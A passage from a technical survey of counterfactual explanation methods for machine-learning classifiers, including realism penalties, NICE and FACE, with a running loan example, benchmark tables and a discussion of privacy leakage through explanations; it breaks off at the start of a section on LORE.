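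*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows, in theory and on tabular and image data, that this assumption can fail because autoencoders can perfectly rebuild inputs far from anything in their training data. For example, a linear autoencoder that compresses income and debt into one number might learn the straight line through customers A and B. It would then rebuild every point on that line exactly, including an income of 12 with a debt of −8. The bank's model would approve that customer and the realism penalty would be zero, so only the distance terms would keep the search away from this point.

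Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that a good autoencoder may be unobtainable. They used one for only one of their three datasets, the handwritten digits. They had too few brain scans to train a good one on data with so many dimensions, and they saw no need for one with the invoices because they judged every permitted combination of values to be reasonable.

### A pull towards the desired class

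An autoencoder trained on all the data also ignores which class an input belongs to. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of an image of a 5 that CEM's loss altered until the classifier labelled it a 3, though it still looked like a 5. The paper's method, CEGP, adds a loss term that pulls the search towards a *prototype*, a representative of the new class.

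To build prototypes, CEGP uses the black box to label a sample of data. An encoder, the compressing half of an autoencoder, turns each example into a short code. The prototype for each class is the average code of the K examples in that class nearest to the query instance. The extra loss term is θ times the squared distance between the counterfactual's code and the nearest prototype of another class. Without a trained encoder, CEGP can use a search structure called a k-d tree to find a single real example from the other class to serve as the prototype.

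For the loan applicant, the nearest approved customer is A, with an income of 34 and a debt of 4. Consider a stripped-down loss, the squared scaled distance from the applicant plus θ times the squared scaled distance from A. Its minimum lies on the straight line between the two women, a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of the way along:

| θ | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7 | −0.2 | refused |
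| 1.67 | 32.5 | 6.25 | 0 | granted |
| 9 | 33.6 | 4.6 | 0.44 | granted |

Both features change at every setting, although the smallest valid change needed only one. Van Looveren and Klaise report the same trade-off between sparsity and realism. They also argue that some extra changes make sense. In their breast cancer data, for example, if the largest cell radius rises, the average radius should usually rise too.

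On handwritten digits, the prototype term cut the search from 5,158 gradient steps to 835. It also improved realism, measured by comparing how well two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the old, rebuilt each counterfactual. The ratio of their errors (lower is better) fell from 1.56 to 1.36 with CEM's autoencoder term and to 1.16 with the prototype term instead. Because this measure relies on autoencoders, it has the problem that Bouman and Heskes describe.

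Prototypes can also be misleading because they are averages. If the bank approves some people with low debts and others with high incomes, the average of the two groups may describe nobody. In the loan data, the midpoint between A and B is an income of 39.5 and a debt of 7. A badly trained encoder makes this worse because it can give similar codes to very different customers. The k-d tree method avoids averaging, but it pulls the counterfactual towards one person, who may be unusual.

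### Searching through a generator

REVISE and C-CHVAE instead use the data model to generate candidates. Both use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), whose decoder can turn new codes into new examples that resemble the training data. They search the *latent space*, the space of codes, and every candidate is an output of the decoder.

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduces REVISE. The method encodes the query instance and follows the gradient through both the decoder and the black box until the decision changes, so the user needs a trained VAE and a differentiable black box. The loss is still a prediction error plus λ times the distance in the original features.

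Decoder outputs can still be impossible. In the tests, a neural network predicted that one client would default on credit card debt, and the client's counterfactual had a latest bill of 2,060 but a highest bill over the last six months of 1,549. Joshi and colleagues note this contradiction and suggest that searching in the original features, with explicit constraints, could remove it. The same counterfactual lowers the client's latest payment from 80 to nothing, although paying less is an odd way to avoid default.

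On a linear model, they raised λ, the weight on distance, from 0.00001 to 10, but the average distance stayed at about 3,607. A likely explanation is that the decoder doesn't reproduce even an unaltered client exactly, and that this error makes up most of the measured distance. If so, some of the changes the method recommends come only from the VAE's inaccuracy. The median counterfactual changed nine features, while an earlier method based on integer programming changed two.

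*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) presents C-CHVAE, which needs only query access to the classifier. It perturbs the input's latent code, decodes the result and queries the classifier, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It measures distance between codes, so nobody has to define how far apart two occupations are. Its VAE also conditions on fixed features such as age, which steers the search towards what is typical for similar people.

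That convenience depends on the VAE having learned a sensible arrangement of customers. The user must choose a suitable probability distribution for every feature, such as one for counts and another for positive amounts. *TABCF* (2024) notes that most generative models come from image research and adapt poorly to tables that mix numbers and categories. Even with a good VAE, the suggested changes may be hard to make. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured difficulty by how many percentiles each feature has to move (raising savings from the 45th percentile to the 65th counts as 20), and found that realistic counterfactuals tended to be harder to reach.

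A generator may also hide what the black box has learned. *Faithfulness* is how well a counterfactual reflects what the black box has learned, and *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) found that REVISE's counterfactuals were more faithful when the black box had itself learned a realistic picture of the data. An auditor would want to see any absurd applications that a bank's model approves, but a good VAE would filter them out.

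### A minimum density

*Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPCEF, which defines realism explicitly by requiring a counterfactual's probability density, among examples of the desired class, to reach a threshold. PPCEF calculates this density with a *normalising flow*, a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the density can be calculated at any point. The user has to train the flow on labelled data, and the black box must be differentiable.

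The loss is the distance plus λ times two shortfalls, which measure how far the approval probability falls below 0.5 plus a small margin and how far the density falls below the threshold. Once both shortfalls are zero, only the distance is left to minimise, so the method avoids most of DiCE's overshoot. Replacing the first shortfall with cross-entropy, a standard training loss that keeps decreasing as the predicted probability of the desired outcome rises, raised the average distance on a dataset of law students from 0.37 to 0.97.

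Wielopolski and colleagues set the threshold at the median density of the training data, so about half of the real examples count as implausible. A stricter threshold can also make the counterfactual more distant or impossible to find, as Tan and colleagues note about their own density penalty. If the flow overestimates the density of an empty region, gradient descent may well end up there, because a search for the lowest-loss acceptable point tends to find the data model's mistakes.

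### Does a realism term make counterfactuals realistic?

Guidotti states in a survey that a plausibility penalty in the loss does not guarantee plausible counterfactuals. Wielopolski and colleagues' comparison provides a test of this. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that reached the comparison's density threshold when the black box was a logistic regression. The first method listed has no realism term.

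| Dataset | Wachter and colleagues | CEM | CEGP | PPCEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 11% | 14% | 9% | 100% |
| Law | 39% | 26% | 49% | 100% |
| Audit | 2% | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| HELOC | 0% | 7% | 29% | 100% |
| Blobs | 4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Digits | 8% | 1% | 11% | 100% |
| Wine | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Guidotti is clearly right about CEM and CEGP. CEM's autoencoder term did better than no realism term on only two of the seven datasets, and CEGP's prototypes did so on three.

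The test that makes PPCEF look like an exception uses the same flow that PPCEF optimises. An earlier method by Artelt and Hammer enforces a density threshold as a strict constraint, using a simpler density model built from bell curves. At most 40% of its counterfactuals passed the flow-based test on any dataset. Whether a counterfactual counts as plausible therefore depends heavily on the density model used in the test.

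PPCEF has mixed results on independent measures. The *local outlier factor* compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, and a value near 1 is normal. PPCEF scored between 1.01 and 1.12 on five datasets but over 40 million on Audit and HELOC. Values that large probably reflect duplicate records, which make the measured density around a neighbour almost infinite. Isolation forest, another outlier detector, rated the same counterfactuals as normal on average. So a penalty can secure a high score on one measure of plausibility, but Guidotti's claim still holds for plausibility in general.

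### What the weights decide

Each term added to the loss needs a weight, which sets how much of one quality to trade for another, and people value these qualities differently. If the loss for the four candidates in the first loan table is the scaled cost plus w times the distance to the nearest reference customer, the best candidate depends on w. When w is below about 0.43, the best candidate is to cut the debt to 5. Between 0.43 and 3.6, it is to raise the income to 40, and above 3.6, it is to match customer A in both. The choice of w therefore determines whether the bank tells a woman to repay half her debt or to earn a third more, but the explanation she receives does not include w.

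Researchers usually choose weights for technical reasons. Mothilal and colleagues chose theirs by comparing diversity and proximity scores across different values. They used the same weights for everyone because explaining decisions to different people under different settings seemed problematic. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) ran DiCE with one counterfactual and a diversity weight of 0, which maximised the number of valid answers. These settings may be reasonable for a baseline, but they remove the diversity that distinguishes DiCE.

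A poorly chosen weight can even produce answers that don't change the decision. When Wielopolski and colleagues set PPCEF's λ to 1 on the law data, 98% of the answers were plausible but only 48% changed the decision. Setting λ to 2 increased that share to 99%. Raising it to 1,000 made the average distance about a third larger, with almost no gain in validity.

*ACE* (2025) uses a strict rule instead of a weighted term. It gives an infinite penalty to any candidate whose local outlier factor is above a cut-off, so it rejects implausible candidates however close they are to the original input. Setting the cut-off, typically 1.5, still requires judgement, and an applicant whose circumstances are unusual but real may exceed it.

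Other researchers want domain experts to have more say. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) objects that density-based methods usually don't let experts adjust the constraints. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) adds expert knowledge to DiCE's loss. Mothilal and colleagues would go further and let the person receiving the explanation set the relative importance of the features through an interactive interface. An applicant who can't earn more but could sell her car to reduce her debt would then decide for herself what counts as a small change.

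## Starting from the nearest real example: NICE

Instance-based methods keep counterfactuals realistic by starting from the record of a real person who already gets the desired prediction from the model being explained. This is more direct than training a data model.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

The simplest method measures the distance from the query instance to every reference example that gets the other decision, and returns the closest, called the *nearest unlike neighbour*. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for probing models, finds counterfactuals this way. For our loan applicant, the neighbour is customer A, with an income of 34 and a debt of 4. A is certain to be a valid counterfactual because the model has already approved it, and the search takes only one pass through the data.

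A real neighbour usually differs from the query instance in too many ways to be useful. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. A man weighing 80 kg drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the limit. One real case under the limit differs only in that the six units were drunk over an hour and a half, which gives the man something he can act on. Another real case, a woman who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours, differs in too many ways to help him.

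Keane and Smyth looked for pairs like the first one in 20 well-known datasets. They compared cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary and counted a pair as good if the cases differed in at most two features. The blood-alcohol dataset had the highest share of good pairs, at 1.5%. In a German credit dataset, 99.9% of the 177,000 pairs differed in more than four features.

These percentages exaggerate the shortage. Exact matching treats incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 as different, and a person needs only one good neighbour. In the Abalone data (measurements of shellfish), the share of good pairs rounds to zero, yet just over 20% of cases have a good counterfactual once near-equal values count as equal. The average across the five datasets that Keane and Smyth used to test their method was about 11%, so most cases still lack a good counterfactual.

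### Reusing the difference between two known cases

Keane and Smyth's method treats the few good pairs as hints about which features to change:

1. Collect all the good pairs in the reference data.
2. Find the pair whose refused member is most similar to the applicant.
3. Take the features in which that pair differs, and copy the approved member's values for them into the applicant's record.
4. Query the model. If it still refuses, keep the same features but try the values of other approved cases, nearest first.

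The loan data have only two features, so every pair would count as good. Suppose instead that a good pair may differ in only one feature. Two pairs qualify, C with B and D with B, and both differ in income. The applicant is closest to C, so the method copies B's income of 45 into her record. The model approves the changed record, which is a scaled distance of 1.875 from the original. The method never changes her debt, because no pair in this small dataset differs in debt alone. It can also fail to find any counterfactual. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 14 would still have a score of −0.3 with B's income, and A's income is lower than B's.

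On the five test datasets, steps 1 to 3 raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and step 4 raised it to just under 94%. The counterfactuals from step 3 were about 1.2 times as far from the query instance as the good ones already in the data, and those from step 4 about 1.1 times. Keane and Smyth tested no users, so they are assuming that people find two-feature counterfactuals good. The 94% may not carry over to other data. In the much larger NICE experiments below, a reimplementation found counterfactuals for only 63% of a neural network's decisions and 48% of a random forest's.

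### Copying one value at a time

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) return to a single neighbour in *NICE* (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) and ask how many of its feature values the applicant needs to adopt. The method first finds the nearest unlike neighbour among the examples that the model classifies correctly. For a loan, these are approved customers who repaid. The model's decisions are better founded around such customers, and another model trained on the same data is more likely to make the same decisions.

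NICE then lists the features in which the neighbour differs from the query instance. In each round it tries copying each listed feature from the neighbour on its own, scores the results with a reward function, keeps the best one and removes that feature from the list. It stops as soon as the best candidate gets the desired decision. If no earlier candidate does, the last round ends at the neighbour itself, so the search always finds a counterfactual. With 20 differing features, NICE tests at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 candidates, compared with 6.7 × 10^20 in the full grid.

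With A as the neighbour and the scaled cost as the distance, the loan takes one round:

| Copied from A | Income, debt | Approval probability | Decision | Scaled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 34, 10 | 0.35 | refused | 0.5 |
| Debt | 30, 4 | 0.55 | granted | 1.2 |

NICE returns the second row, which is a smaller change than A's 1.7. It still overshoots the best answer, a debt of 5, because NICE copies A's values unchanged, and A's debt is 4.

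The user chooses among three rewards. The *sparsity* reward is the rise in the prediction score, here 0.28 for debt and 0.09 for income. A copy that raises the score more should leave fewer copies to make. The *proximity* reward divides this rise by the distance the copy adds, which gives 0.23 for debt and 0.17 for income. The *plausibility* reward multiplies the rise by the drop in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the previous section's doubts about that error apply here too. Another problem is that a copy that both lowers the score and looks less realistic gets a positive reward, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

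The proximity reward doesn't guarantee the closest mixture either. Suppose the neighbour had an income of 45 and a debt of 9. Copying the debt gains slightly more probability per unit of distance (0.21 against 0.19), so NICE copies it first. The applicant is still refused, so NICE has to copy the income as well, for a total distance of 2.075. Copying only the income would have got her the loan at a distance of 1.875. NICE misses that answer because its search stops only if the candidate with the highest reward changes the decision. The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package that includes NICE, makes this stopping rule clear.

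### What the experiments found

Brughmans and colleagues explained 200 decisions by a neural network and 200 by a random forest on each of 40 datasets. They compared ten methods: NICE with each reward, NICE without any copying (the plain neighbour), and six others, including DiCE and CEGP. For each decision they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10. These are the average results of the four NICE versions on the neural networks:

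| | Plain neighbour | Sparsity reward | Proximity reward | Plausibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity rank | 5.17 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Proximity rank | 5.10 | 1.86 | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| Plausibility rank | 3.10 | 4.07 | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Also valid for the random forest | 94.3% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Time per explanation | 4 ms | 15 ms | 20 ms | 81 ms |

The sparsity and proximity rewards give nearly the same results, so the choice is between a small change and a realistic one. The plausibility reward is a reasonable compromise, but anyone who cares only about realism can skip the copying and use the plain neighbour. The plain neighbour did significantly better than the version optimised for plausibility on all four alternative measures of plausibility.

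The fourth row also suggests that checking for correct classification is worthwhile. The What-If Tool is almost the same as the plain neighbour, but it skips this check and scales distances differently. Only 85.6% of its counterfactuals for the network were also valid for the random forest. The gap was smaller from forest to network, at 80.9% against 78.7%.

NICE's lead over the other methods needs more careful interpretation. All four versions of NICE explained every decision, while DiCE explained 70% of the neural networks' decisions and CEGP 77%. Brughmans and colleagues gave a method the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual, so the rankings for sparsity, proximity and plausibility partly measure coverage a second time. DiCE took 131 seconds per explanation on the neural networks, but Brughmans and colleagues ran it without gradients to compare all the methods on equal terms.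 A bank that owns its network would have no reason to run DiCE without gradients.

One person from the Adult income data shows how the versions differ. The model predicts that a divorced saleswoman of 52, who works 60 hours a week, earns less than $50,000 a year. With the sparsity or proximity reward, NICE changes only her capital gains, from $0 to $5,178. With the plausibility reward, it also raises her age to 54, perhaps because people with larger gains tend to be older. The plain neighbour is a real woman of 54 with the same gains who works 50 hours a week. Using her whole record as the counterfactual also cuts the saleswoman's hours, which would be poor advice for earning more.

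### When the neighbour is a poor guide

NICE needs only query access to the model, but the queries must return the prediction score as well as the decision. If the model returned only "refused", NICE couldn't tell whether copying a value had helped until the decision changed. It also needs labelled reference data for each explanation, and a company may have deleted that data or may not be free to use it.

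The result then depends on the distance used to pick the neighbour. NICE's distance counts any change of category as 1 and divides each numerical change by the feature's range. If the bank's customers have incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, A lies at 0.16 from the applicant and B at 0.15. NICE would then start from B and return a counterfactual in which she earns 45. One very rich customer could widen the income range tenfold, and every rise in income would then count a tenth as much.

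Sparse data cause a similar problem. Without A, the applicant's nearest approved neighbour is B under either distance, so NICE no longer suggests cutting her debt, even though the model hasn't changed. Biased data are harder to notice. If the bank has lent to few single women, a single woman's nearest approved neighbour may well be married or male, and NICE will try copying those values along with the rest.

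One fix is to hold such features constant, but then NICE is no longer guaranteed to find an answer. If the applicant can't reduce her debt, NICE can copy only A's income of 34, and the bank still refuses her. NICE could instead search for approved customers who already share her fixed values, which leads to B here, but with ten fixed features there may be no such customer.

NICE can also produce the absurd mixtures mentioned earlier. The Adult dataset records education twice, once as a named level and once as a number, and nothing in NICE stops it from copying one without the other.

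### Disclosing other people's records

Plain neighbour selection discloses private data, although Brughmans and colleagues find counterfactuals attractive partly because they let a company explain a decision without doing so. The applicant sees the features in which A differs from her and can infer that A matches her in all the others, so she can reconstruct A's entire record. If the record includes a postcode, an age and an occupation, she may be able to work out who A is and learn what A owes. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an *explanation linkage attack*. NICE reveals less, because the applicant sees only the copied debt and can't tell which of her other values A shares.

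Goethals and colleagues propose *k-anonymous* explanations, each of which fits at least k people. For example, the bank might give an income of 30 to 40 with a debt of 2 to 6. These ranges can include combinations that the bank would refuse, such as an income of 30 with a debt of 6, which has a score of −0.2. They therefore introduce pureness, a measure of how valid such an explanation is. They found that blurring only the explanations gave better results than blurring the whole dataset.

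Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, measured the exposure on four datasets. They counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly, then ran a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to infer whether a given person was in the training data. The attacker had no access to the model, only released counterfactuals and a small sample of similar people. An attack score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

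| Dataset | Exact matches per NICE counterfactual | Attack on real examples | Attack on NICE | Attack on DiCE | Attack on Wachter and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 3.02 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| HELOC | 0.00 | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult | 0.76 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS income | 0.11 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

More matches don't always mean more exposure. Compas describes 6,172 people by only eight features, so many of them have identical records, and a record shared by three people doesn't identify any one of them. In HELOC, which has 23 features, NICE's mixtures almost never matched a real customer.

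Babaei and colleagues conclude that instance-based counterfactuals leak more. The results on HELOC support this, but on Compas the attack worked best against Wachter and colleagues' method, which reproduced no records. On the two income datasets, the differences are negligible.

The low scores are not very reassuring, though, because they average over everyone in the data, while the harm falls on the few people whose records are exposed. On Adult, the attack was barely better than guessing even when every counterfactual was a real training record. When Babaei and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms on HELOC, the attack identified 4.7% of the training members from real examples, 1.9% from NICE and 0.9% from DiCE. Limiting each customer to a few queries wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker can pool the explanations that many customers receive.

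Some privacy defences would not stop a method like NICE from exposing other people's records. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that training a model with privacy protection need not make its explanations worse. But such training limits what the model reveals about its data, and NICE copies values straight from the records. *What If, But Privately* (2025) lets an applicant retrieve the nearest accepted record without showing the bank her own data, but she still receives someone else's record. Babaei and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy (calibrated random noise) to the search for counterfactuals, or giving everyone the same few typical examples. Typical examples would expose fewer people, but most applicants would be further from them than from their nearest neighbours.

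## Following a path of real examples: FACE

*FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations; Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) looks for an approved customer whom the applicant could reach in small steps, each ending at another real person's record. NICE, by contrast, picks its neighbour by distance alone, even if no customers lie between that neighbour and the applicant. FACE needs only to query the model for its decisions and its confidence in each one.

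Poyiadzi and colleagues' first objection to searching for the closest counterfactual is that it may lie in a region with no data. The advice may then be impossible to follow, as when an insurer tells a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. Models also tend to be less reliable in such regions, so a borrower who follows the advice might get the loan and then default.

The second complaint is that a realistic counterfactual may still be out of reach. Many people earn twice as much as a low-skilled mortgage applicant, but the applicant may need new skills before earning that much. Poyiadzi and colleagues would accept a more distant counterfactual if a continuous path of real examples leads to it.

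### The graph and the search

FACE works in five steps:

1. Treat every reference example as a node in a graph, and link the pairs that are close together.
2. Give each link a weight, which is lower where the data are denser.
3. Remove links that break the user's rules, such as those that lower someone's age.
4. Keep as possible endpoints the examples that get the desired decision with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
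5. Find the path from the query instance to an endpoint with the lowest total weight.

The last step uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outwards from the start and always extends the cheapest path found so far.

There are three ways to build the graph. One links examples within a distance limit and measures density with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves up. The weight of the link between examples x_i and x_j is then

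w_ij = f(p((x_i + x_j)/2)) × d(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the estimated density at the midpoint of the link, d is the distance, and f is a function that falls as density rises. Poyiadzi and colleagues use f = −log p in their toy experiment. A link through a density of 0.01 then has about 6.6 times the weight of an equally long link through a density of 0.5.

The other two constructions link examples that lie within a distance limit or link each example to its k nearest neighbours. Both estimate density from the lengths of the links, since neighbours are closer together where data are dense.

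### The loan applicant's path

Suppose the limit for a link is a scaled cost of 1.0, and the weights are plain lengths without the density factor. The applicant then has one path to an approved customer:

| Step | Change in income | Length | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant to C | 30 to 35 | 0.625 | refused |
| C to D | 35 to 39 | 0.5 | refused |
| D to B | 39 to 45 | 0.75 | granted |

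FACE returns B, which it reaches by a path with a total weight of 1.875. Customer A is closer to the applicant, at a distance of 1.7, but has no links because even its nearest neighbour, C, is 1.325 away. To match B, the applicant would have to earn 50% more, although an income of 40 or a debt of 5 would be enough. Neither of those points is a real record, so FACE cannot return them.

### What the demonstrations test

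Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrate FACE on a two-dimensional toy dataset and on handwritten digits. On the toy data, they explain a small neural network's decision with each type of graph, starting with strict settings and relaxing them. With k nearest neighbours, for example, FACE finds no counterfactual at k = 2 and a distance limit of 0.25, a good one at k = 4 and 0.35, and a bad one at k = 10 and 0.80. On the digits, it connects each of two images of a zero to an eight through a series of real images, most of them other zeros.

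These examples show that the algorithm follows dense data when its settings are right. They don't show whether a person could follow such a path, because neither dataset describes people. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave it to future work to use real data that change over time and to check whether FACE's suggestions match the changes that really happen.

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues tested FACE on real tabular data using *CARLA*, their software library for benchmarking counterfactual methods, but scored only the endpoints of its paths. FACE found valid counterfactuals for at least 94% of the refused people in the Adult income data and for all of those in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. On the credit data, however, at least 95% of the counterfactuals changed the person's age, the one feature that was supposed to stay fixed. This is a limit of CARLA's implementation, which can fix only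 yes/no features, and not of the algorithm, but it shows how much depends on step 3.

Some users of FACE also discard the path. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used CARLA's version of FACE as a baseline for recommending sequences of actions. That version returns only an endpoint, so the experiments applied the changes in random order.

### Sensitivity to the settings

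In the loan example, the limit on link length determines the advice:

| Longest link allowed | Counterfactual with plain lengths |
|---|---|
| below 0.75 | none |
| from 0.75 to just below 1.7 | B (earn 45) |
| 1.7 or more | A (earn 34 and cut the debt to 4) |

At 1.7, the applicant has a direct link to A, and FACE gives the same answer as picking the nearest approved customer.

Density weights can change this answer, but they add another setting, the width of the density estimate. Suppose the limit is 1.7 and the estimate places a bell curve on each of the four customers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in scaled units. The lowest-weight path to B then has a weight of about 2.5 and the one to A about 3.2, so FACE returns B. If only the standard deviation changes, to 1.0, the weights are about 4.1 for B and 4.0 for A, and FACE returns A.

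The units also matter, because measuring income in millions instead of thousands multiplies every density by 1,000 and changes how −log p balances density against length. If a density rises above 1, −log p becomes negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle negative weights.

Counting links is worse, because the path with the fewest links tends to avoid dense regions, even if that means a long detour, as Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012) prove in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*. Links between nearest neighbours are longer where data are sparse, so fewer are needed to cover the same distance.

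Some published formulas also need correcting before use. In FACE's weight for the k-nearest-neighbour graph, the link length should be raised to the power of the number of features, as in Alamgir and von Luxburg's version. FACE's pseudocode removes a link only if it is both too long and permitted by the user's rules, so it would keep the forbidden links, contrary to the paper's description. Two later methods, FACEGroup and one version of LocalFACE, multiply length by the density itself, which penalises paths through dense regions.

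### People with no path

A strict limit leaves people in sparse regions without any links. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* that these people are often members of underrepresented groups. A looser limit would connect them but would also allow large jumps across empty space for everyone else.

LocalFACE, a method by Small and colleagues, drops the distance limit for links. It accepts a link of any length if the data are dense enough along the whole line between the two examples, not just at the midpoint. It also avoids building a graph of the whole dataset. It first moves from neighbour to neighbour towards higher model scores until the decision changes, then builds a small graph between the start and that endpoint and searches it for the best path. Small and colleagues applied it to a model that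 predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge, looking at 50 neighbouring patients at each step. Someone with no dense data nearby would still have no path, because the density check would reject the links.

Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *FACEGroup*, use the gaps to study fairness. They split the graph into its disconnected parts and compare, for example, how many counterfactuals are needed to cover the refused women and the refused men, and how much change those counterfactuals require. In the loan graph with a limit of 1.0, A forms one part and everyone else forms another. A part that contains only refused people would be a warning sign, but the cause could be that the model treats them badly, that the dataset contains too few people like them, or that the limit is too strict.

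### Large datasets and many features

Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, estimate that the graph for 100,000 examples takes close to 80 gigabytes of memory, assuming a weight for every pair of examples. Linking each example only to its 50 nearest neighbours leaves at most 5 million links to store, compared with 10 billion entries in the full table. Valero-Leal and colleagues also multiply the search time by the number of possible endpoints, as Poyiadzi and colleagues do, but a single run of Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path to every node.

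Large numbers of features are harder to handle, because examples become sparse and density estimates unreliable. Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, compared graph paths with the true shortest paths in distributions whose density they knew. They inferred density from link lengths, as two of FACE's constructions do. The graph paths approached the true ones extremely slowly as the sample grew, even for a simple bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions. With more dimensions, the paths also became jagged. They got better results by estimating density with a normalising flow and then smoothing the path.

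They also found that dividing length by density makes paths take huge detours through the centre of the data when there are many features. FACE's logarithm should largely prevent this. In a standard normal distribution with 20 features, 1/p is about 22,000 times as large at a typical point as at the centre, while −log p is only about 1.5 times as large.

DAACE, a method by Valero-Leal and colleagues, doesn't use a graph. It learns a density from the data and uses a genetic algorithm to place a counterfactual and a few intermediate points anywhere in the feature space, minimising the same density-weighted length that FACE approximates. In tests on 15 synthetic datasets, one intermediate point was usually enough, and DAACE found shorter paths than FACE even when FACE had the true density. DAACE also doesn't show the applicant other people's records, whereas FACE's path to B would reveal three.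 But Valero-Leal and colleagues use the density-weighted length as their measure of actionability, so the tests don't show whether a person could follow DAACE's paths more easily.

For images, later methods search for continuous paths. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) follows a path through a generative model's latent space, using a distance measure that keeps the path close to realistic images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) derives its distance measure from vision models trained to resist adversarial perturbations, so that people should also see a short path as a small change.

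### Can one person follow a chain of different people?

These repairs help FACE find dense paths, but a dense path may not be feasible. C, D and B are three different people, each observed at one moment, and perhaps none of them has ever had a pay rise. Valero-Leal and colleagues call the link between paths and actionability a hypothesis, and Small and colleagues call density a proxy for feasibility.

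The chain does show that people with each intermediate combination of values exist, which rules out the absurd mixtures that NICE can produce. If the data include skills, a path to a higher salary may well pass through people with better qualifications, as Poyiadzi and colleagues hope.

But real examples along a path don't show that anyone moves from one to the next. A bank may have customers of every age from 60 down to 30, but no customer can get younger. Poyiadzi and colleagues call rules against such changes essential, thereby conceding that density alone can't establish feasibility. FACE also gives each step the same weight in both directions, so it treats getting out of debt as no harder than getting into it. High density is ambiguous too, since many customers may earn 35 either because people often pass through that income on the way up or because they get stuck there.

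A gap in the data also doesn't prove that a route is impossible. FACE rules out A because no customer in this small sample has a debt between 4 and 10, but the applicant could still repay her loan month by month and pass through every value in between. For debts, at least, the gap probably reflects the sample more than any limit on what she can do.

Records of the same people over time would be better evidence. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) train a model on such records to predict a person's next state from the current one, and give each change a weight equal to −log of its predicted probability. If 20% of people like the applicant halve their debt within a year and 2% raise their income by half, the weights are about 1.6 and 3.9. Unlike in FACE, a change and its reverse can have different weights, and a change that never happens gets a weight large enough to rule it out.

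Madaan and Bedathur report that their method achieves lower costs than existing methods, measured by cost functions that human experts wrote. But two of their three datasets are synthetic and the third adds invented yearly changes to the Adult data, so the tests show that the method can recover patterns that researchers built into the data. How often people make a change also doesn't necessarily show how easy it is. For example, people may rarely halve their debts because they don't know that it would get them a loan.

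The people who managed a change may also have had advantages that the data don't record, such as a family able to help. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) account for hidden conditions that may differ between a person's first and second application. Where possible, they use *recourse data*, which pair observations of the same person before and after they act on a recommendation. A bank could collect such data by recording what happens to the applicants it advises.

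A person may be unable to finish a path even if others have completed it. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, therefore compare paths by how many different counterfactuals remain reachable after each step. Taking a full-time job, for instance, may rule out further study. The loan applicant might prefer a slightly longer path if its first steps would be useful even without the expected pay rise.

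## Reading counterfactuals from a surrogate decision tree: LORE

NICE and FACE can only suggest feature values that appear in someone's record. Decision-tree methods give rules, such as "the bank would approve you with a debt of 7 or less". These rules come from a surrogate tree, so they are only as reliable as the tree's approximation of the black box.

### From leaves to rules

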